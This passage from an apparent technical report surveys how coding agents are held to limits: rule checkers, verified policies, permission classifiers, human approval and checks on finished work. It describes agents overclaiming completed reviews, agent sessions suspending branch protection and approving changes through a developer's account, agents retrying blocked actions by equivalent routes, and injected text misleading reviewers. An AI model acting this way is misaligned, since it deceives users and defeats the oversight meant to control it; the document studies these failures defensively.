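Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec on LangChain, a framework for building agents. AgentSpec intercepts the function that runs each round of the agent's loop and can check rules before an action, after the result, or when the agent finishes. The production rule has to run before the action, because the live orders have already changed by the time a result comes back.

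The researchers tested hand-written rules on coding agents with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, possibly because it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the share is 91.5%. On inspection, the researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. The test had no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

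Results in two other domains look better. With rules, a robot arm completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, compared with up to 79% of the tasks in a category without rules. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the rules in all eight traffic scenarios. But the rules in both domains were written for known hazards, so these results provide little evidence of how well rules prevent hazards that their writers did not foresee.

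Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for coding agents, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds. Waiting for a person to answer would take far longer.

### A rule that depends on the history of the run

Suppose the team later wants to remove an old column from `orders`. A complete ban on dropping columns would block this, and a better rule is that the agent must first confirm that a backup exists. The command is the same with or without a backup, so a check that sees only the command can't apply this rule. The check also needs a record of earlier tool calls and their results.

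A model can falsely report that it made a backup, so its report isn't enough evidence. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate for tool calls that relies only on facts from actual tool results and from what the user has said.

An AgentSpec predicate can receive the trajectory, so a programmer could write the backup check by hand, but the language has no expression for order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. With two invented tools, `drop_column` and `check_backup`, the backup rule in its language would be roughly:

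```
before(
    drop_column(table = t), True,
    f: check_backup(table = u),
    u == t && output(f) == "complete"
)
```

The agent can call `drop_column` only after its call to `check_backup` on the same table has returned "complete". `True` means the requirement has no exceptions.

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the formal language of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Number the tool calls in order, and let Tᵢ be the tool used in call i, xᵢ the table it names and yᵢ its result:

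`∀i: Tᵢ = drop_column ⇒ ∃j: j < i ∧ Tⱼ = check_backup ∧ xⱼ = xᵢ ∧ yⱼ = "complete"`

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. It then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. If the agent tries to drop a column without an earlier backup, no continuation can satisfy the rule, because any later backup would come after the drop. Agent-C therefore discards the call before the tool runs.

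With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and have the model generate a different one. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error instead of retrying.

Agent-C also accepts rules that require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it", but it can't force the model to take that action. If the model stops before closing the file, the run ends with an error status. The proof that runs comply with the rules covers only runs that end without an error status.

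Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no policy:

| Model and setting | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Completed within policy, alone | Completed within policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
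| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% refers to the shop's and the airline's policies, which the researchers encoded by hand. Their soundness theorem already predicts this result, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Despite the 100%, Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C left a fifth of the shop tasks and more than half of the airline tasks unfinished.

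The gains in the last two columns mean that Agent-C often steered agents to a permitted way of finishing a task, which a plain refusal might not have done. Agents may not have finished more tasks overall, though, because a task that an agent completes by breaking a policy counts as zero.

Agent-C is much slower than AgentSpec's checks. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333. On the shop tasks with a smaller Qwen model, sending the whole prompt again used 31% more input tokens and 67% more output tokens than generating only the rejected call again.

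### A policy program with a proof

With AgentSpec and Agent-C, a person normally writes the rule in a special-purpose language. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a plain-language request, such as "never write to any database except staging". A language model uses the request to write both a Python function that allows or denies an action and the conditions that the function must meet.

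The system then refines both in three steps. It looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates tests and has the model revise the function until they pass. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove the statement

`{C_pre} p {C_post}`

which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the postconditions C_post hold when it ends. For the production ban, a postcondition could be that the function returns "deny" whenever the action writes data and the database isn't staging. A test checks this for a few inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets the preconditions.

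The proof doesn't cover where those inputs come from. During a run, a language model reads the agent's proposed action and fills in the function's arguments. If the model fills in `staging` for a script that connects to production, the function will follow its verified rule and allow a write to production.

On a benchmark of attacks such as injected text, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models tested. A much simpler guardrail, which asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, also reduced it to 0%. But agents completed more of their tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3%, compared with 40.2% under the simpler guardrail.

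Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. They report that successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that verification stopped any attack, although verification could still catch faults that the benchmark doesn't test for.

The response to a violation mattered more. When any violation ended the task, the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call, without an explanation, raised completion to 44.6%. Telling the agent which policy it had broken and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. Doing both gave 63.3% completion and no successful attacks. A harness should therefore probably block the call and explain why. The agents in Boundary-Bench received only a system error.

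### Tool permissions and untrusted text

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that sets permissions for each tool. A rule allows or forbids a tool call depending on its arguments, and can specify a fallback for a blocked call. For the gift note, Progent could allow `run_sql` when the address is staging and forbid it otherwise. A language model can also write rules for each request, so that the agent receives only the permissions the task needs.

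Some tasks need more permissions after they have started. Progent can have a model examine a tool result and decide whether to change the rules, which uses extra tokens. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. In the example, a comment in an old migration script might claim that the job needs production access.

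CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that plans the work. That model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each call. The comment in the old script can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read the script.

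CaMeL uses more tokens than a single agent because it needs two models and a complete program. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but much coding work isn't like that, since the agent has to read the old migration scripts before it can write the new one. CaMeL also doesn't address an agent that oversteps without any outside influence. If the planning model adds an unrequested cleanup of `orders`, the step that drops the columns will be in its program from the start.

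### Declaring a change before making it

A harness can also require agents to declare their own limits. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for several agents that work on the same code at once. Before writing anything, each agent declares the exact version of the code it starts from and the files or lines it intends to change. It can also list changes that may become necessary, but it doesn't have permission to make them in advance. When it attempts one, the system checks the change against the other agents' current declarations. The system denies any write that the agent's declaration doesn't cover.

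Nikolaev gives an informal argument that no change outside the declared scope can then get through, given four assumptions: every change passes through the system's own broker, registering a declaration either succeeds completely or has no effect, the locks keep out other writers, and a final check covers the resulting files.

A language model can write a declaration, so a declaration doesn't establish what the agent is authorised to change. An agent could declare an edit outside the developer's two folders, and Claim Plane could admit it if no other agent had claimed the file. A person would have to write or approve the declaration for it to limit scope as the gift-note spec does.

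Nikolaev (2026), in a second paper titled *Claim Plane*, tested the system on 30 pairs of features, running each pair three times under four arrangements. A run passed if both features worked and the combined code did too:

| Arrangement | Runs that passed | Runs in which the agents worked one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once, no declarations | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claim Plane, strict mode | 50.0% | 96.7% |
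| Claim Plane, flexible mode | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 100% |

Strict mode doubled the pass rate, almost entirely by making the agents take turns. A team can arrange that without Claim Plane for about a quarter of the cost per run. The intervals are also wide, because the 30 pairs come from only seven tasks.

The flexible mode is more informative about rules in general. It stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to make a change it hadn't declared. In 45 of those, the declaration named the file but not the lines, and 15 of the attempts were within ten lines of a declared region. More than half of the stops came in pairs that the benchmark labels as free of conflict. The enforcement worked as designed, but the planner couldn't predict which lines the work would touch. A limit on whole folders, such as the one in the gift-note spec, should cause far fewer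 stops of this kind.

### What the perfect scores cover

Several of these systems report a result of 0% or 100%, but such a figure can mean little, as an example from ordinary access control shows. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used a model to turn written policies into rules for the Policy Machine, a reference program from NIST. The program gave the answer that the compiled rules required in all 390 test requests. But the program can't check conditions, so one version of the rules granted conditional permissions at all times, which gave more access than the written policy for 98 of 715 permissions.

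| System | Perfect result | Rules it refers to | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No hazardous tasks completed | Hand-written rules for known hazards | A robot arm, ten categories of hazard |
| Agent-C | 100% conformance | Hand-encoded customer-service policies | A simulated shop and airline |
| VeriGuard | 0% attack success | Policy functions written by a model | Ten simulated scenarios with four types of attack |
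| VeriGuard | 100% accuracy | Which roles may see which patient data | Questions to a hospital agent |
| Policy Machine | 390 of 390 correct answers | Rules compiled by a model | Access requests, with no agent involved |

None of these results comes from a coding agent with a command line. The closest is AgentSpec's test on risky code, where the rules flagged 79% of attempts. VeriGuard was less accurate on a benchmark of web tasks than in its second result. It caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, depending on the model, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked should have been allowed.

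### From a proved rule to a safe agent

The argument that a proved rule guarantees safety has three premises besides the proof:

1. The rule captures what its author wants to prevent.
2. The description of each tool matches what the tool does.
3. Every action that could cause the harm passes through the check.

If all three are true and the checker works, the harm can't happen. The proof shows only that the checker or the policy function works.

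The backup rule shows how easily the premise about intent fails. It compares tables but not databases, so a backup of staging would permit the agent to drop a column from production. It also accepts a backup from last week, which lacks every order placed since. Both gaps are easy to close once someone notices them, but a third is harder. An agent can follow the rule completely and still act out of scope, by confirming a backup and then dropping two columns nobody mentioned. To catch that, the rule would need a list of the columns to remove, which exists only if the developer has written it.

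A proof can't show that a rule matches the intent behind it, because the intent isn't a formal object that a verifier could compare with the rule. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the value of their verification depends on the user checking that the generated constraints match the intent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise treats its rules as an executable policy, not as a proof that the policy is complete.

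Accurate tool descriptions are a realistic assumption for τ-bench, where each tool does one narrow thing, such as looking up an order. Even there, Agent-C relies on functions from the tool's developers to read the system's state, and it assumes that no other process changes that state. If `check_backup` returned "complete" as soon as a backup job started, the rule would allow the drop before the backup had finished.

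The assumption is much weaker for coding agents. Their main tool is usually a shell, which accepts free text that can do almost anything. Unless someone builds a `drop_column` tool, a rule has to recognise a dropped column inside a command, a script, or a script that calls another script. AgentSpec checks source code for risky patterns in this way and describes the checks as an initial safeguard. A company can make its rules far more dependable by giving the agent a few narrow database tools and no other access to the database.

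That only works if the agent has no other route. Nikolaev's safety argument does not cover routes outside the broker, and he notes that the guarantee is weaker when a coding tool provides no way to intercept its calls. File and network restrictions must close the remaining routes, so the two kinds of limit depend on each other.

Some commands reach production without the agent running them, such as when the release process later runs a script the agent saved. A rule on `run_sql` doesn't check those commands. The rule on saving files in `migrations/` would catch the script, but only because the rule's author considered what happens to the file afterwards.

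### The case for partial rules

The rules are still useful, even though these objections defeat the claim of a guarantee. An agent that drops columns to be tidy has no reason to disguise the command, so a simple rule that matches the command will catch many such accidents. Kamath and colleagues' comparison supports this. They also wrote the shop's policies as AgentSpec rules, which lack Agent-C's guarantee. With Qwen3-32B, conformance rose from 37.7% to 84.1%, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 25.5% to 37.4%.

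The case is weaker if the agent treats a refusal as an obstacle. As in Boundary-Bench, an agent that can't run one command may try an equivalent, which the rule's author may not have listed. This is another reason to explain the refusal and to write rules that permit a few known actions instead of forbidding a list of bad ones.

A partial rule is also easy to mistake for a complete one. The safest description of the production rule is that `run_sql` rejects any call that the predicates identify as a write to an address other than staging. This claim is narrower than "the agent can't change production", but the team can test it.

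### Who writes and maintains the rules

Writing rules by hand used to be the main expense, but language models have nearly eliminated it. For *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules at $0.028 each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. All 607 compiled within two attempts, though a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that its generated rules covered substantially more of the source text than earlier hand-coded ones, which suggests that people leave a lot out when they write rules by hand.

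Rules written by language models have varied in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules for the shop that scored the same as the hand-written ones but included some unnecessary checks. OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky code. They missed some cases because o1 treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive. For the robot arm, o1 turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

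Automatic translation can also weaken a limit without anyone deciding to. The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) compiles rules such as "close the windows when the air conditioning comes on". If the compiler can't validate the arguments of the action a rule requires, it drops the executable version and keeps the rule as advice. This prevents invalid commands, but the rule is no longer enforced, so the developer needs to see a list of the rules affected.

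People still have to review the formal rules, which are harder to read than prose, and most users of spec tools already skim the specifications their agents write. Testing the rules on example calls is more realistic. For the backup rule, a reviewer could try a call that drops a database with no backup, one with a backup of the wrong database, and one with a valid backup, and check that the rule allows only the last. *ToolGuardian* recommends test scenarios written by independent authors, along with mutation tests, which deliberately introduce errors into the rules to see whether the tests fail.

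Responsibility for each rule probably has to rest with whoever knows the relevant facts. The team that runs the databases knows which addresses are live, so it should own the production rule for every project. Only the developer knows which columns this task may remove. Both kinds of rule need review when the tools change. If someone replaces `drop_column` with a more general `alter_table` tool, the backup rule will stop triggering without any error message.

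## Approval of actions by people and by classifiers

A policy rule can block every command that drops a column, but checking whether the developer wanted a particular column dropped requires reading the request. Harnesses leave such decisions to a permission gate, where a person or a classifier allows or blocks each proposed action. For the gift-note migration, the developer makes this decision in Claude Code's Manual mode, and a second language model makes it in auto mode.

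### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention people experience when they must approve one harmless command after another. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

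The approval rate alone can't establish that. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so an attentive developer would also approve nearly all of them. Developers also often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In Claude Code, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and Anthropic documents it as the way to tell the agent what to change.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among Codex users inside OpenAI. A sizable minority allowed every command that begins with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do.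 Approval prompts that appear too often can therefore protect less than ones that appear rarely, because people turn them off.

### How auto mode decides

The miss rate of a gate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Auto mode tries to keep both low without spending much computation on routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation describe these steps:

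1. Claude Code applies its deny, ask and allow rules, and a deny or ask rule takes effect whatever the classifier would have decided. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still let a command through. Claude Code suspends broad ones, such as "any Python command", because they would let nearly everything skip the classifier.
2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can review such edits through version control.
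3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same input again and reasons about it before deciding.

The slower check exists because the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March 2026 tests. Using both stages cut that rate to 0.4%, but raised the share of real out-of-scope actions the system missed from 6.6% to 17%.

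The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the output of commands, because that could contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up.

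The rules Anthropic gives the classifier differ in strength. A "hard deny" rule, such as the default one against sending private data outside, blocks the action even if the user asked for it. A "soft deny" rule blocks the action unless a written exception applies or the user's message describes that exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does.

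When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the run ends. If a review produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

If the agent saves a migration script that also drops the two unused-looking columns, auto mode doesn't review the save, because `migrations/` is inside the project. It does review the command that runs the script on staging. The classifier is instructed to judge what a script does, so it has a fair chance of detecting the extra lines. Like a rule on `run_sql`, auto mode can't check a script that the release process runs.

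### Auto-review in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex runs commands without review if its sandbox already permits them. A separate Codex agent decides only on requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include commands that need more privileges, blocked network connections, edits outside the writable folders, and calls to outside tools that require approval.

The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. Along with the user's messages and the proposed action, it gets the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could in principle check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it. It is also more exposed to a persuasive agent or to hostile text in a file. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer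 into approving commands the user had not approved.

When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent must then find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a single retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

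Trębacz and colleagues trace 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how rarely this interrupts anyone. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the seven denied cases and stopped for the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The reviewer approves about 99% of actions, a higher rate than that of Claude Code users, who supposedly suffer from approval fatigue. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how carefully anyone is reviewing. The more important test is whether the reviewer blocks dangerous actions, and it denied 90.3% of a synthetic set of out-of-scope cases. OpenAI says the system is not a guarantee and can't catch harm an agent does within the sandbox.

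### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

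The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one side blocked, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a tired person adds little protection.

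The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. This decline is more direct evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure, although testers who got through that many prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

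The study is limited because each person saw only one dangerous command, and it was blatant. The testers worked in a disposable environment on projects that weren't their own, so they had little to lose. A developer would probably read a command that will change the shop's live orders more carefully. The study also gives no figure for how often the people or the classifier would block a harmless command. Anthropic, which commissioned the study, sells the classifier.

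Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss for routine prompts. It is much weaker evidence about the few decisions that people take seriously, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and if they preferred manual approval for work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious harm however well people reviewed them.

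### Why the miss rates differ so much

Published miss rates for auto mode run from about 6% to 81%:

| Test | Dangerous cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | 12% before changes to the classifier, 7% after |
| Anthropic's tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
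| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real out-of-scope actions | 17% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026 | 142 out-of-scope actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, but with so few misses the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions at Anthropic, and either an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The set therefore excludes out-of-scope actions that nobody noticed, which would probably be harder for a classifier to catch too.

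In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't name a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall from 12% to 7% combines this set with the attacks Anthropic had already studied. If the unseen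 set also started at 12%, these changes imply a rate just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems genuine. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real work, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. (Trajectory Labs tested attacks through injected text separately.)

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests, none involving a malicious person, to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how explicitly they state the action, how many targets they match, and whether those targets belong to a low-risk or a production system. The permitted targets follow mechanically from the ticket number, owner and environment in the request, and the forbidden ones have similar names.

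Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labeled each as in or out of scope by comparing it with the list of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 out-of-scope actions and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from edits to files inside the project, which nothing reviewed. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions and 51 of the 115 misses. AmPermBench keeps its records of jobs and stored objects in the project folder, so editing a file there can count as deleting someone's data. Most code projects aren't organised like that, although some do keep the configuration of live systems in project files. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the misses, and without it the miss rate would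 be 64%.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed, missing 64 of 91 out-of-scope actions (70.3%) and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones. These errors fit its design, because it doesn't see command output, which may be the only place that shows the difference between two jobs with nearly identical names. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to broad commands instead of checking whether each target is permitted. On production systems it blocked more of both the permitted and the out-of-scope actions, and its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

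The gate made little difference overall on these tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely with permission checks bypassed and 32.8% in auto mode. The tasks are synthetic, each request ran once, and Claude Code's default classifier model has since changed to Sonnet 5, so the current rate may differ.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and simple arithmetic supports them. A miss rate is an average over the cases that the tester chose. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of blatant cases and 70% of ambiguous ones, and let a be the share of ambiguous cases in the test:

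`miss rate = 0.05 × (1 − a) + 0.70 × a`

If a classifier misses 5% of clear cases and 70% of ambiguous ones, its overall miss rate is 7% when 3% of cases are ambiguous, 17% when 18% are, and 70% when all are. The 5% and 70% rates are invented for illustration, but changing only the share of ambiguous cases reproduces most of the range in the table. A team can't pick the right figure from the table without knowing how its own developers phrase their requests. "Run this script on staging" is probably closer to the top of the table, and "get rid of the old jobs" to the bottom. When Anthropic launched the feature, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* gave ambiguous intent as the first example of when risky actions may get through.

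### False alarms and misses in a long run

Even a small false alarm rate adds up, because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. Let N be the number of actions in a run, D the number of dangerous ones, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. On average:

`false alarms = (N − D) × f`

`misses = D × m`

If an agent takes 5,000 actions overnight and five of them are dangerous, a classifier with a false-positive rate f of 0.4% blocks about 20 harmless actions. With a miss rate m of 17%, it blocks about four of the dangerous actions and misses 0.85 on average. About five out of six blocks are false alarms, even though the classifier allows 99.6% of harmless actions.

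Each false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the block is reported to the agent, which continues without waiting for a person. But auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. At these rates, the run would reach that limit after about 4,100 actions, with most of the blocks on harmless actions, and then wait for someone to wake up. Codex counts denials within a window of 50 reviews, so scattered false alarms wouldn't stop it.

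The number of misses depends far more on which miss rate applies:

| Miss rate | Expected misses among five dangerous actions | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes) | 0.35 | 30% |
| 17% (real out-of-scope actions) | 0.85 | 61% |
| 81% (AmPermBench) | 4.05 | Over 99% |

The last column assumes that the misses are independent. In practice, an agent that gets one harmful action through may well repeat it, so misses would tend to cluster. The last row leaves out the higher false alarm rate on ambiguous work. Auto mode blocked 49 of the 253 actions in AmPermBench, and at that rate a session would reach 20 blocks after about a hundred actions that change something.

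None of these rates is low enough for a command that could destroy the live `orders` table. The developer could write an ask rule for the migration command, and Claude Code would apply that rule before the classifier. The whole job would then produce one prompt instead of hundreds, and a person is more likely to read it. But going by the tester study, even people who have seen few prompts approve most dangerous commands, so the staging-only password is still the better protection.

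### Approvals that an agent submits

A gate that requires a person's approval must also verify that a person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for an audit and wanted to show that every change to its product had approval from someone other than its author. At the time, Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once that acted through his GitHub account.

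From 3 October 2026, GitHub accepted a change into the main branch only if it had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, all 263 merges in the study had met this rule. Manji excluded routine updates by a bot from this count. For 71 of the merges (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of agent work.

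Manji decided on some of the 71 changes himself and had a session pass on his decisions. He left others to sessions that he had told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which changes he had decided on, and GitHub's records don't show it either. The other 192 merges were approved from the accounts of two engineers, at least one of whom also used agents to draft reviews.

GitHub enforced the rule every time, but the rule checked whether two accounts were involved, and the company wanted to know whether two people were. Manji's account could also change the rule. In the weeks before 3 October, agent sessions suspended it several times, and they made every change to the branch protection that Manji found in the saved transcripts.

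The gate also didn't check whether the conditions attached to an approval had been met. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as plain approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The version that runs can also differ from the one a person approved, so an approval should count only for the exact version it names.

Manji studied his own practice at one small company, but any team whose agents use a developer's login has the same gap in its records. He recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a list of people, and preventing agents from changing the rules. An agent's note saying who decided would add little, because the agent writes it.

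Separate accounts would show that a person had approved, but not how closely they had looked. The engineer who used review agents told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

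## Checking the finished work against the specification

An acceptance check is a test, proof or review of whether finished work meets the specification. Limits on individual actions can't replace it, because an agent could obey every limit in the gift-note spec and still deliver a `gift_note` column that the order code never fills.

The agent's closing report is only a claim, because the model can write it without doing the work. Evidence is something that would probably look different if the agent hadn't done the work, such as the result of a query listing the columns of the `orders` table on staging.

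### False reports of finished work

An agent overclaims when it claims in its final response to have done work, but its trajectory shows otherwise. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures this with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent has to review a collection of files. One task is to vet mathematical proofs, and another is to decide whether a payments service is ready to ship. All the files fit in each model's context window, so no agent has to skip any for lack of space.

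A program counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file had reached the model. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files read. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
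| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The figure ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%, so training an agent to avoid false statements wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

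Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete. The defect figures combine all five tasks, so some of the differences may come from harder tasks producing more false claims.

Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. Counting files rather than lines is lenient, however, which lowers the rates. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line.

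In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 agent reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This count includes small errors, such as a wrong number of files.

A separate set of 339 claims came from cases where the agent admitted the problem after a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many came with real edits and passing tests. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve each case.

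Yang and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trajectory. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 59.7% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector is useful for deciding which reports to read closely, but it misses about one in eight unfaithful claims.

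### Refusing a submission without evidence

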